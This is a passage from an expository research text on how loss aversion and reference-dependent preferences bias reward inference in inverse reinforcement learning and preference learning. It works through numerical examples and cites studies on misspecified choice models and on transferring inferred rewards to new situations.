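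*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) studies agents that have linear rewards, plan optimally and face a catastrophic state. Across 495 configurations, they behaved as though losses weighed more than gains. They played safe near the catastrophe when their environment tended to improve, even though the risky option had the higher immediate expected value, and gambled when the environment tended to decline. These mathematical results and simulations don't show that people's caution has this origin. But they mean that an observer who sees a person refuse gambles can't conclude from that alone that the person is loss-averse, and would need to know what else the person stands to lose.

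Observing the person's choices in both frames shows whether fear of ruin explains the refusal. The final outcomes, and so the danger of ruin, are the same in both frames, so an agent who feared ruin would refuse the toss both times. A person who refuses it in only one frame must be responding to something that changes with the description, such as the reference point.

The choice reverses only if lambda is above 1.5, because the toss has a value of 75 − 50 × lambda in the loss frame. A person with the average lambda of 1.955 from Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis would refuse it, but a person with the average of 1.31 from Walasek, Mullett and Stewart would not. Even with a lambda of 1.31, the person is less keen on the toss in the loss frame, where its advantage is 9.5 instead of 25. With β at 0.1, they accept it 72 percent of the time in the loss frame and 92 percent in the gain frame.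 An expected-utility learner cannot fit that difference either.

With a lambda of 2, the person prefers the sure amount whenever their reference point lies between w + 50 and w + 150, and the toss when it lies outside that range. A learner without information about what the person expected therefore can't predict which they will choose.

### Pooling answers from both frames

In practice, a learner usually treats answers that contradict its model as noise and fits the reward that best explains the data overall. A person with a λ of 2 and a β of 0.1 accepts the toss about 8 percent of the time in the loss frame and 92 percent in the gain frame. A developer who doesn't record the frame sees only the overall acceptance rate, which depends on how many answers came from each frame.

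If the frames are equally common, the overall rate is 50 percent. The learner then concludes that the person is indifferent between the toss and the sure amount, although the person is never indifferent in either frame. If 80 percent of the answers come from the loss frame, the acceptance rate is

0.8 × 0.076 + 0.2 × 0.924 = 0.245

Inverting the Boltzmann formula gives

gap = ln(0.245 / 0.755) / 0.1 ≈ −11

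where the true gap is +25. The learner has put the two options in the wrong order.

The learner could instead assume that reward is linear in money, which fixes the gap at +25, and find the β that makes the answers most probable. The table gives both results for different mixtures of frames.

| Share of answers from the loss frame | Acceptance rate | Inferred gap, if β is held at 0.1 | Inferred β, if the gap is held at +25 |
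|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | +25 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 75% | +11 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 25% | −11 | 0 |
| 100% | 8% | −25 | 0 |

The person's lambda and true reward are the same in every row. The inferred gap goes from +25 to −25 only because the developer asks different questions. Even with 1,000 answers, 80 percent of them from the loss frame, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap is about −13 to −10, far below +25.

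The last column shows how a learner can mistake a bias for noise. A β of zero describes random choice, but this person gives the same answer 92 percent of the time within each frame. The learner misses that consistency because its model doesn't distinguish the two frames.

Developers sometimes estimate β in a similar way. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) describes a calibration phase in which people give feedback about a reward function that the robot already knows. The robot then picks the β that makes that feedback most probable. The paper presents this as a simple method for studying how much β matters, not as a practical recipe. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable without some such step. But if the known reward is a number of dollars or points, and people react to it as gains and losses,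 the calibration will count their loss aversion as randomness.

The misreading also affects predictions about choices that don't involve losses. Suppose half of the person's answers are about the toss, with the two frames equally common, and the other half are about whether they would rather receive 125 dollars or 100. They pick the 125 dollars 92 percent of the time. Both questions have a gap of 25 dollars, and the person chooses the larger amount 71 percent of the time overall, so a learner fitting a single β to all the answers sets it to about 0.036 instead of 0.1. It then predicts that the person turns down the 125 dollars 29 percent of the time, when the actual rate is 8 percent. With such a low β, the learner also treats each of the person's other answers as weak evidence about what they want.

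Letting β vary between questions helps only partly. The survey describes work by Daniels-Koch and Freedman that makes β a function of the question. If the learner assumes utility is linear in money, the only β that fits the loss frame is −0.1, which describes someone who tends to choose the worse option on purpose. β is usually restricted to zero or above, so the best the learner can do is set β to zero for the loss-frame answers, which means ignoring them. This is better than pooling the two frames because it leaves the gain-frame answers intact, but the learner would first have to work out which answers to ignore.

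In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the general case where a learner pools answers like these. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data, such as who gave the answer, what criterion they were using and various kinds of irrationality. An unrecorded reference point fits the definition. They prove that the standard method, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to comparisons, ranks options by their Borda count. This voting rule here scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the other options.

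Ranking by votes ignores how strongly people prefer an option in each context. Suppose that 60 percent of the answers to the coin-toss question come from people in the loss frame, and 40 percent from people who had been counting on 250 dollars, so their reference point is w + 250. For the second group, the sure amount is a shortfall of 150, with a value of −300, and the toss has a value of −250, so they prefer the toss by 50. The weighted average of the two groups' valuations favours the toss by 5, and the true reward favours it by 25. But at a β of 0.1, only 44 percent of the answers are for the toss, so the learner infers that the toss is worth about 2 less than the sure amount.

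Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling can be harmless. If the hidden context adds independent random noise with the same distribution to every option, the learned ranking will normally match the ranking by average utility. A moving reference point doesn't meet this condition. When it moves from w to w + 100, the value of the sure amount falls by 100 and the value of the toss falls by 150, because only the toss can now produce a loss. The shift always lowers the value of the option with the possible loss by more, so the effect doesn't average out.

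A better method of pooling wouldn't solve the problem in general. Another of their theorems shows that no method that learns only from comparisons with hidden context can always recover the average utilities, even from unlimited data. For a loss-averse person, recovering those averages wouldn't be enough anyway, because they already include the extra weight on losses.

A simulation of a robot moving among pedestrians suggests that extra data does little for the expected-utility learner when users are loss-averse. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), simulated users compared pairs of robot actions with uncertain results. Some users chose by CPT, with a lambda of 2.25 or 3. One learner assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the CPT parameters along with the reward. The study measured each learner's regret, the value lost when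 it picks a different action from the one the user would pick. The CPT learner's regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the expected-utility learner's stayed at a higher level. When users chose by expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better.

Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner may distort the reward to explain the users' choices. They measured regret, which assesses the chosen actions and not the learned reward, so their results don't establish this. All their users were simulated, and they were loss-averse but also overweighted rare events, so loss aversion would be only part of the cause of any distortion.

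### Trading time against money

Engineers often describe a reward function as a weighted sum of features, such as travel time, cost and safety. They need to infer the ratio between the weights from the data, for example how many dollars an hour of travel is worth. Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended prospect theory to riskless choices between goods, where losses and disadvantages again have more impact than gains and advantages. The ratio therefore depends on which feature the person is giving up.

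Suppose a person's true value of time is 30 dollars an hour, so 10 minutes is worth 5 dollars. They compare each option with their usual trip, count time and money separately, and have a lambda of 2 for both. If they can pay to arrive 10 minutes sooner, the time is a gain worth 5 and each dollar they pay counts double. They will pay at most 2.50 dollars, which implies an hour is worth 15 dollars. If someone offers them money to arrive 10 minutes later, the lost time counts as 10 and each dollar they receive counts once. They will want at least 10 dollars, which implies an hour is worth 60 dollars.

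In the first case the inferred ratio is the true ratio divided by lambda, and in the second it is the true ratio multiplied by lambda. The two differ by a factor of lambda squared, which is 4 when lambda is 2, 1.7 when lambda is 1.31, and 3.8 when lambda is 1.955. This gap appears even though the choices involve no risk and the person makes no random errors. With a lambda of 2, a learner that has seen only one kind of trade will infer a precise and consistent value of time that is half or double the true one.

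The gap arises only if the person judges gains and losses of time and money separately. Someone who combined the two into a single total before judging it as a gain or a loss would pay up to 5 dollars to save 10 minutes and want at least 5 dollars to lose 10 minutes. The simulated users of Tung and colleagues do this, since their reference point applies to the weighted sum of all the features. Whether real people judge time and money separately is an empirical question.

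In *Discrete choices and the trade-off between money and time*, De Borger and Fosgerau (2008) tested it on 2,131 Danish car drivers. Each driver described a recent trip and then chose eight times between two versions of it that differed in time and cost. Two choices were about paying to save time, and two were about accepting a slower trip to save money. In two others, one option was faster than the actual trip and the other was cheaper, so both were gains. In the last two, one option was slower and the other more expensive, so both were losses. The table compares the drivers' median values of time with those the theory predicts for the person with a lambda of 2.

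| Type of choice | Time | Money | Predicted value, if the truth is 30 dollars an hour | Danish drivers, kroner an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to save time | gain | loss | 15 | 8.7 |
| Faster or cheaper | gain | gain | 30 | 14.6 |
| Slower or dearer | loss | loss | 30 | 24.9 |
| Accept a slower trip to save money | loss | gain | 60 | 38.4 |

The drivers' highest value is about 4.4 times their lowest. The theory with a single lambda predicts that the two middle values will be equal, but they are not. De Borger and Fosgerau explain the difference by letting drivers be more loss-averse about time than about money. Their estimates imply a lambda of about 2.7 for time and 1.6 for cost, which multiply to give the factor of 4.4. A model that used these two parameters to explain the differences between the four values fitted the 16,559 choices almost exactly as well as a model with a separate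 parameter for each value.

The choices were hypothetical, and drivers may have preferred their actual trip out of inertia. Inertia would lower the amount they pay to save time and raise the amount they want for losing it, so it could account for some of the factor of 4.4. It doesn't explain why the two middle values differ, because neither of those choices included the actual trip.

Each driver also answered one question in which one option was both slower and more expensive than the other. The worse option was chosen by 11.5 percent of drivers. The rate was 17.0 percent when the worse option was the driver's actual trip and 4.3 percent when the better option was. The learner assumes Boltzmann choice, under which mistakes become more common as the options get closer in value, but it shouldn't matter which option is the actual trip. Inertia and loss aversion would both produce the difference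 between the two rates.

Diminishing sensitivity also distorts the inferred reward. The drivers' sensitivity to cost diminished faster than their sensitivity to time, so the value a learner infers for each minute rises with the number of minutes at stake. By De Borger and Fosgerau's estimates, doubling the time difference raises the apparent value of a minute by about a third, even though the model gives the driver a constant value of time.

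De Borger and Fosgerau estimate that constant value, which governments use to decide whether a new road is worth building, at about 19 kroner an hour. This is close to the geometric mean of the highest and lowest values. They assume that people underweight gains as much as they overweight losses, which they call natural but say they cannot verify. If people instead weigh gains correctly and only overweight losses, as the person with a lambda of 2 does, the true value is 14.6 kroner, the one from the choices between two gains. If people weigh losses correctly and underweight gains, it is 24.9. The choices fit all three assumptions equally well, because we can infer from them how much more a loss weighs than a gain, but not which weight, if either, is undistorted.

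## Why does the inferred reward fail in new situations?

An expected-utility learner can fit every choice a loss-averse person has made and still predict their next choice badly. The fitted reward depends on details of the original situation that the learner never recorded, such as the size of the bets, how the person grouped costs and what they expected to happen. If one of these details changes, the reward may no longer predict the person's choices.

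### Bigger and smaller bets

Suppose a person turns down an even chance of winning 110 dollars or losing 100, and would do so at any level of wealth. Loss aversion explains this. If value is linear in gains and in losses, anyone who weighs losses more than 1.1 times as heavily as gains (a lambda above 1.1) refuses, and getting richer makes no difference if their reference point is always their current wealth. An expected-utility learner has no reference point, so it has to explain the refusal by assuming that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

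This explanation has an absurd consequence. Rabin (2000) proved in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses the 110-dollar bet at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any amount, however large.

The proof adds up utilities. Let the last 100 dollars the person owns be worth 1 unit. The person refuses the bet, so the next 110 dollars add at most 1 unit. If the person becomes 110 dollars richer, the last 100 dollars they own are the later part of those 110, so they are worth at most 10/11 of a unit. The person still refuses the bet, so the following 110 dollars also add at most 10/11. The limit on each further 110 dollars is 10/11 of the limit on the 110 before it. The sum 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … never exceeds 11, so no prize can be worth more than 11 units.

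Losing the same amount matters more as the person gets poorer. The top 100 dollars of the person's wealth are worth 1 unit, and the 100 below that are worth at least as much. Someone 200 dollars poorer still refuses the bet, so the top 100 dollars of their remaining wealth must be worth at least as much as the 110 they could win, which are worth at least 1.1 units. By the same reasoning, the minimum value of each 100 dollars rises by a factor of 1.1 with each further 200 dollars of loss. Losing 1,000 dollars therefore takes away at least 2 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.464), or about 12.2 units, which is more than any prize can add.

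The same calculation gives limits for smaller losses. The table compares these limits with the choices of a loss-averse person whose lambda is 1.1, just high enough to make the 110-dollar bet unattractive.

| Possible loss in a coin toss | An expected-utility maximiser refuses every prize up to at least | The loss-averse person accepts any prize above |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 220 | 220 |
| 400 | 550 | 440 |
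| 600 | 990 | 660 |
| 800 | 2,090 | 880 |
| 1,000 | any amount | 1,100 |

The result doesn't depend much on the person refusing the bet at every level of wealth. Even if an expected-utility maximiser would stop refusing it once they were 10,000 dollars richer, they would still refuse to risk 1,000 dollars for any prize below about 700,000 dollars.

A learner usually fits a formula with a parameter for caution. A standard choice is exponential utility, u(x) = 1 − exp(−a × x), where a higher a means more caution. A person with a lambda of 2 is indifferent about a coin toss that wins 200 dollars or loses 100, and exponential utility reproduces that indifference when a is about 0.0048. With that value, the formula predicts that the person will reject every coin toss that risks 145 dollars or more, whatever the prize. In fact, the person would risk 145 dollars for any prize above 290.

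The error goes the other way when the data come from large bets. If the data show that the same person is indifferent to a bet that wins 20,000 dollars or loses 10,000, the learner infers a value of a that is 100 times smaller. It then predicts that the person will risk 100 dollars to win 101, when they would want at least 200.

Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, describes a reply to Rabin by Cox and Sadiraj, who argue that the problem affects expected utility of wealth but not expected utility of income. A function of income values a bet by what it would add to or take from the money the person already has. This avoids the absurd refusals, but it also makes current wealth a reference point, so a learner that adopts it no longer assumes that only final outcomes matter.

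Another defence keeps the assumption that people value final wealth but changes how they weight probabilities. If a person gives the better half of a coin toss a weight below 0.476 instead of 0.5, they will refuse the 110-dollar bet even with straight-line utility, and they will still accept large bets with good odds. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) extends arguments like Rabin's to general alternatives to expected utility. The extension needs further assumptions, including one about how people treat a small bet when they already face other risks, so it doesn't rule out probability weighting in every case. A learner therefore can't tell from refusals of small bets which departure from expected utility caused them.

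### Grouping costs differently

Suppose a person can walk to a goal that is worth 8 to them, and each step costs 1. They feel each step as a separate loss and have a lambda of 2, so they value a trip of n steps at 8 − 2n. They go if the trip is shorter than 4 steps. An expected-utility learner that takes the cost of a step to be 1 infers that the goal is worth 4.

Adding Boltzmann noise doesn't expose the mistake. The log-odds of going (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of going to the chance of staying) are β × (8 − 2n). The learner's formula is β′ × (G − n), where G is the value of the goal and β′ is the learner's estimate of β. These agree for every number of steps n when G is 4 and β′ is twice β. The learner therefore fits the data perfectly but halves the value of the goal and overestimates the person's consistency.

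Now suppose a map shows the person the whole trip as a single total. A trip of 6 steps to a goal worth 8 is a net gain of 2, with no loss in it. The person prefers to take any trip of fewer than 8 steps and is indifferent at 8. With β at 1, they accept the 6-step trip 88 percent of the time, while the learner trained on separate steps predicts 2 percent. A learner trained on totals makes the opposite mistake. It correctly values the goal at 8, but predicts that the person will take the 6-step trip 88 percent of the time even when they feel each step separately, when they actually take it 2 percent of the time.

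Economists call this grouping bracketing. A person who judges each step separately brackets narrowly, and one who judges the whole trip brackets broadly. The inferred reward transfers well as long as the bracketing stays the same. In a new town with longer paths, the learner's value of 4 still predicts the walks of someone who judges each step separately. The inferred reward fails when the display changes or when a robot uses it to act for the person. If each step the robot takes lowers the person's reward by 1, the robot won't fetch things 5, 6 or 7 steps away, although each trip would leave the person better off.

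Bracketing also matters for repeated bets. Take the coin toss that wins 150 dollars or loses 100, which a person with a lambda of 2 values at −25 when it is a single bet. If they consider three such tosses as one package, the possible totals are 450, 200, −50 and −300 dollars, with chances of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The value of the package is

450/8 + 3 × 200/8 − 2 × (3 × 50/8) − 2 × (300/8) = 18.75

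so they accept it. A package of 100 tosses gains 2,500 dollars on average and has less than a 2 percent chance of ending in a loss. The exponential learner refuses it. With exponential utility, the expected value of exp(−a × total) for independent bets is the product of the values for each bet, so a function that rejects one toss rejects any number of them.

### What the buyer expected

A person's expectations can change the inferred reward even when the options and their descriptions stay the same. *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) proposes that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected to happen. In this model, the value of an outcome combines the ordinary value of what the person ends up with and a gain-loss value, which compares the outcome with the expectation separately for each good, such as shoes and money.

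Suppose a pair of shoes is worth 100 to a buyer. In the gain-loss part, a gain has a weight of 1 and a loss has a weight of 3. Counting both parts, a gain has a weight of 2 and a loss has a weight of 4, so this buyer is about as loss-averse overall as the earlier person with a lambda of 2.

If the buyer did not expect to buy, then buying the shoes at price p is a gain of shoes and a loss of money:

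Buy: (100 − p) + 100 − 3p = 200 − 4p
Don't buy: 0

She buys only if the price is below 50. If she expected to buy at that price, then buying brings no surprise, while leaving without the shoes is a gain of money and a loss of shoes:

Buy: 100 − p
Don't buy: 0 + p − 300 = p − 300

Now she buys at any price up to 200. At prices between 50 and 200, a buyer will do whichever she expects to do, so both plans are self-consistent. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a personal equilibrium. An observer who sees only prices and purchases would infer that the shoes are worth 50 to a buyer who expects not to buy and 200 to one who expects to buy, although they are worth 100 to both.

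The buyer may also be unsure beforehand whether she will buy the shoes. In the model, she then compares the outcome with each possibility she considered, weighted by its probability. If she put probability q on buying the shoes at the price she finds, the highest price she accepts is 100 × (1 + q) / (2 − q).

| Probability she gave to buying | Highest price she accepts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 25% | 71 |
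| 50% | 100 |
| 75% | 140 |
| 100% | 200 |

An expected-utility learner gets the right value only if the buyer's expectations happened to be evenly balanced or, possibly, if the buyer plans well. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest that a person who can choose among self-consistent plans will pick the one that looks best in advance. Planning to buy and then buying is worth 100 − p, and planning not to buy is worth 0, so a buyer who knows the price and plans ahead will buy at prices up to 100. The learner's error should therefore be larger for impulse purchases and surprise offers than for planned purchases.

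This matters for any system that learns from people while also influencing what they expect. Suppose a shopping assistant has put the same shoes in a buyer's basket at a price of 120 so often that she thinks there is more than a 64 percent chance she will buy them. According to the formula, she accepts, and the assistant infers that the shoes are worth at least 120 to her. An assistant that rarely suggested the shoes would see her refuse and infer a value below 120. Once she fully expects to buy, paying 120 leaves her 20 worse off than if she had never planned to buy. But she now values leaving without the shoes at −180, so she keeps buying. Each purchase reinforces both her expectation and the assistant's estimate.

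It is unclear how strong such a loop would be with real people, because expectations did little to explain who swapped objects in the experiment by Campos-Mercade and colleagues.

### Adding the reference point to the state

In the standard framework, a reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. Two buyers in the same shop, with the same money, no shoes and the same price of 90, are in the same state. Any such reward function gives buying the same value for both, so the Boltzmann rule predicts the same chance of a purchase and cannot explain why one tends to buy and the other to refuse. The coin toss in two frames caused the same problem, because the final outcomes were the same but the reference points differed.

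The natural fix is to include the reference point in the state. A buyer who expects shoes is then in a different state from one who doesn't, so a reward function can value the same purchase differently for each. The loss-averse person can then be modelled as an ordinary reward maximiser over a larger set of states.

The repair works only if the learner correctly models how the reference point moves. Suppose a worker has been earning 100 dollars a day and can choose between two schedules for the next two days. One pays 120 dollars and then 110, and the other pays 105 and then 115. For simplicity, assume the worker cares only about gains and losses, with a lambda of 2. The table shows the value of each schedule under two rules for the reference point.

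| Reference point | 120, then 110 | 105, then 115 | Preferred schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 5 + 15 = 20 | 120, then 110 |
| Moves to the previous day's pay | 20 − 20 = 0 | 5 + 10 = 15 | 105, then 115 |

If the reference point moves only part of the way towards the previous day's pay, the preferred schedule changes once that part exceeds about 57 percent. We can't tell which rule is right from one-day choices, because the reference point on the first day is 100 under every rule. A learner could therefore estimate lambda perfectly from thousands of these choices and still pick the wrong schedule.

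Expectations are harder to include than past pay. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, the reference point depends on the person's plans, and those plans depend on the reference point. The usual method of solving a sequence of decisions works backwards from the end and assumes that each state's value depends only on what follows, so it can't handle a reference point that depends on the whole plan. There may also be several plans that are consistent with the expectations they create, as in the shoe example.

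The learner also needs to know whether people foresee changes in their own preferences. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, analysed a similar problem in which preferences change because of impatience. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. The person divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

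Skalse and Abate distinguish three kinds of people with these preferences. A resolute person keeps to the original plan, joins and exercises. A naive person joins and then goes home instead of exercising. A sophisticated person expects to do the same, so never joins. Skalse and Abate prove that IRL generally can't infer enough from people who discount the future in this way to identify the best policy.

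They did not analyse loss aversion, but a free trial produces a similar conflict. Suppose the shoe buyer can take the shoes home for a month, then return them or pay 80. At the shop she would refuse to pay 80, because 200 − 4 × 80 is −120. After a month, she is used to owning the shoes, and her reference point includes both the shoes and the money still in her account. Paying 80 now has a value of 100 − 80 − 3 × 80 = −220, and returning the shoes has a value of −300, so she pays. A naive buyer takes the trial intending to return the shoes but ends up paying, a resolute buyer takes it and returns them, and a sophisticated buyer declines it. An expected-utility learner that sees someone decline a free trial with a free return would probably infer that the shoes have zero or negative value to her.

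### When is a wrong choice model good enough?

Skalse and Abate (2022) gave a more general answer by defining exactly when a learner can rely on a wrong model of how people choose. A choice model here is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The learner assumes a model f, but the person follows a model g. The learner sees the person's behaviour and infers a reward that would produce the same behaviour under f. The model f is robust to g if every reward the learner could infer in this way is equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that the learner would infer an equivalent reward if f were correct, that f can produce any behaviour that g can, and that f and g differ.

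Two rewards are weakly equivalent if they make the same plans best, and strongly equivalent if they rank all plans in the same order. For each sense, the paper works out which errors in the three most common choice models still lead to an inferred reward equivalent to the true one. One of these models, the entropy model, adds a bonus for varied choices.

| Model the learner assumes | Errors that still give the right best plans | Errors that still give the right ranking of all plans |
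|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann choice | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely and no action has zero probability | Only a wrong β |
| Entropy model | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

None of these results is about loss aversion. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which combines and extends their earlier results, notes that none of the three models gives extra weight to losses and leaves prospect theory for future work. But the general definitions can still be applied to a loss-averse person.

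The Boltzmann row explains why an expected-utility learner did well with sure amounts and badly with gambles. Someone who chooses between sure amounts from a fixed reference point picks the larger amount most often, so the inferred reward identifies the best choices correctly. But loss aversion scales up losses and not gains, so their behaviour is not just Boltzmann choice with a different β, and the inferred reward is not guaranteed to rank all plans correctly. It went wrong on plans that include random choices, because these are gambles.

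The loss-averse delivery driver fails even the weaker test, which a choice model passes only if the best action is the most likely one for every possible reward function. The driver most often takes the route that pays 2 in total instead of the one that pays 4, and a single pair of routes like this is enough to fail.

The 2022 paper tests only whether two rewards are equivalent. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* measures how far apart they are, on a scale where 0 means that they rank all plans the same way and 1 is the greatest possible distance. It proves that assuming Boltzmann choice keeps the error within a given limit only if the person behaves like a Boltzmann chooser whose reward is within that limit of the true one. A driver who feels each loss twice as strongly as an equal gain does behave like a Boltzmann chooser with an altered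 reward, but that reward may be further from the true reward than the limit allows. If the two routes are the driver's only options, the distance is 1, because the true reward favours one route and the inferred reward favours the other.

By the same reasoning, loss aversion harms step-by-step planning only when plans mix gains and losses. If every reward is a gain, doubling the losses changes nothing. If every reward is a loss, it doubles the whole reward function, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged and has the same effect as a higher β. Loss aversion would therefore do no harm when we infer the reward of a driver who only loses time and toll money and is equally loss-averse about both.

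A small amount of loss aversion doesn't always cause a small error. The driver values the first route at 10 − 6 × lambda and the second at 2, so the preference flips when lambda passes 1.33. A driver with the lambda of 1.31 from Walasek, Mullett and Stewart's meta-analysis takes the better route, but a driver with a lambda of 1.4 takes the worse one. For any lambda above 1, some combination of bonus and toll makes the driver turn down a worthwhile trip.

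Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this. If a choice model changes smoothly with the reward, then even an arbitrarily small departure from the model in the person's behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This holds for Boltzmann choice and the entropy model, even if the learner considers only reward functions of one fixed overall size. The difficult cases are rewards under which all plans are almost equally good, because a tiny change in behaviour can then indicate the opposite preference. The danger is smaller for a person with strong preferences between plans.

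### Changed environments

Transfer can fail even if the learner has the right choice model. The 2024 paper proves this for rewards inferred in one environment and used in another with different dynamics, meaning different probabilities of moving from state to state. Suppose a commuter takes a bus that is on time half the time, and the learner infers from the commuter's choices that taking the bus is worth 5 on average. The bus could be worth 10 when it is on time and 0 when it is late, or 0 when it is on time and 10 when it is late, and both rewards fit the same choices. If the bus becomes punctual 90 percent of the time, taking it is worth 9 under the first reward and 1 under the second.

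Changing how strongly the person discounts the future causes a similar problem. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a bonus of 9 today and a charge of 10 tomorrow cancel out, so the learner can't tell whether the person's reward includes such a pair. With a discount factor of 0.95, the pair is worth −0.5. Transfer to a new starting state is safe because where the person starts doesn't affect which rewards are equivalent.

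Reward inference can also fail when the learner assumes the wrong dynamics or discount during learning. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three standard models can then guarantee the correct optimal policies. They presumed that a nearly correct discount would give a nearly correct reward, but their later analysis showed that, however small the error in the discount or the dynamics, the inferred reward can be at least about 0.5 away from the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

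The bus example shows how a tiny change can have such a large effect. The reward might be 10,005 for a punctual bus and −9,995 for a late one, which still averages 5 if the bus is on time half the time. If it is on time 51 percent of the time, taking it is worth 205. If the two rewards are swapped, taking it is worth −195. The theorems allow rewards this extreme, but a learner that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose them, so the result describes the worst case rather than the typical one.

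These theorems assume that a person's behaviour stays the same when reward moves between the possible results of an action without changing the average. A loss-averse person's behaviour can change, because moving reward can turn a small gain into a loss. But the theorems still apply to the step-by-step planner if the rewards are measured as the person feels them, with losses already doubled, because these felt rewards affect behaviour only through their average. The bus example therefore still works if its numbers are felt rewards, and even a learner that knows the person's lambda exactly could not predict what they will do when the bus becomes punctual.

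Once the moving reference point is part of the state, the rule that moves it is part of the dynamics. A learner has the dynamics wrong if it assumes the reference point moves 50 percent of the way towards yesterday's pay when it moves 60 percent. If the reward can be any function of the enlarged state, the theorems then rule out a guarantee that the inferred reward will work in new situations. The problem can also arise with an ordinary reward. In the worker's choice between pay schedules, the preference switches at 57 percent, which is between the assumed and true rates, so the learner can predict the wrong choice.

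Limiting the rewards that the learner considers can remove some of the worst cases. Skalse and Abate give the example of functions that reward only a single transition between states. The discount then doesn't affect which plans are best, so a learner with the wrong discount may still find them. But this only works if the true reward is in the restricted set, and the reward of a driver who cares about both bonuses and tolls is not. Limiting the learner to rewards on ordinary states likewise excludes any reward that depends on the reference point, as a loss-averse person's does.

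## How large is the error in simulations?

Hand-picked coin tosses and delivery routes make the error easy to see, but they can't show how large it usually is. To measure that, researchers simulate a person with a known reward function and a known bias, let a learner observe the person's choices, and compare the inferred reward with the true one. Chan and colleagues explain that they didn't recruit real people because an experimenter can't choose a person's biases and can learn the person's true reward only by inferring it, which requires the same assumptions that are being tested.

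Simulations have found large errors, but none measures the error from loss aversion alone. In each, loss aversion was absent, was mixed with other biases, or may have had no effect.

### A known bias in random environments

Chan and colleagues randomly generated 20 small environments. Each has 10 states and two actions, and each action leads by chance to one of two next states. Three of the states each carry an unknown reward with four possible values, which gives 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated person acts for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and the learner uses Bayes' rule to compute each candidate's probability.

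The learner's score is its log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward function. A learner that gives the true function a probability of 1 scores 0, and higher scores are worse. With 64 equally likely candidate functions, a learner that has seen no data scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

The simulations covered eight biases at various strengths, including random error, short-sightedness, optimism and Prospect Bias. Prospect Bias is the loss-averse planner, which shrinks each reward with a logarithm and multiplies losses by c.

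At first, the learner knew which bias the person had and how strong it was. All of the eight biases except Prospect Bias had at least one strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a perfectly rational person.

A bias can help a learner infer rewards because rational people often behave the same way under different rewards. A rational person choosing between a reward of 1 and nothing always takes the reward, and does the same when the reward is 4. A Boltzmann chooser takes the 4 more often than the 1, so a learner can infer the size of the reward from the frequency. Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, where a learner that knows nothing scores 1.39 and lower scores are better. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, it merged in much the same way under all four, and the learner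 still scored 1.38. When it planned only three steps ahead, its behaviour varied with the reward and the learner's score improved to 0.69. The driving simulation tested only short-sightedness.

There is no obvious reason for Prospect Bias to make behaviour more varied, since it only replaces each candidate reward with another one, but it can do so in some cases. Suppose a delivery driver's first route pays 10 and then charges a toll of either 3 or 6, and the second route pays 1 twice. A rational driver takes the first route with either toll. A driver with a lambda of 2 takes it only when the toll is 3, so a learner that knows lambda can work out the toll from one trip. Such cases weren't common enough to give Prospect Bias an advantage in the random environments.

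### Worse than not learning

Chan and colleagues then had the learner assume Boltzmann choice with a β of 10, whatever the person's actual bias. Using this wrong model hurt inference far more than any difference between the biases themselves, and it could leave the learner with a worse estimate than its prior.

The delivery driver example shows how that can happen with loss aversion. Suppose the learner knows everything except the toll's value to the driver, and considers −2, −4, −6 and −8 equally likely. The true value is −4, but the driver has a lambda of 2 and so feels the toll as −8, which makes the two routes seem equally good. In ten trips, the driver takes each route five times. The table shows what different learners conclude when the driver's β is 0.5.

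| Learner's assumption | Probability given to the true toll | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trips and keeps the prior | 25% | 1.39 |
| Lambda of 2, β of 0.5 | 97% | 0.03 |
| Lambda of 1.5, β of 0.5 | 29% | 1.25 |
| Expected utility, β of 0.5 | 1% | 4.61 |
| Expected utility, β of 0.1 | 24% | 1.43 |

The expected-utility learner with the right β puts 76 percent of its probability on −8, the toll as the driver feels it. The error grows with more data, and after 20 trips split evenly between the routes, the learner's log loss is 8.8.

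The learner that assumes a lambda of 1.5 gives its highest probability to the wrong toll, −6, but it is much less wrong than the learner that ignores loss aversion. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found that in many cases a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. For short-sightedness, even a learner that assumed a slightly wrong type of bias did better.

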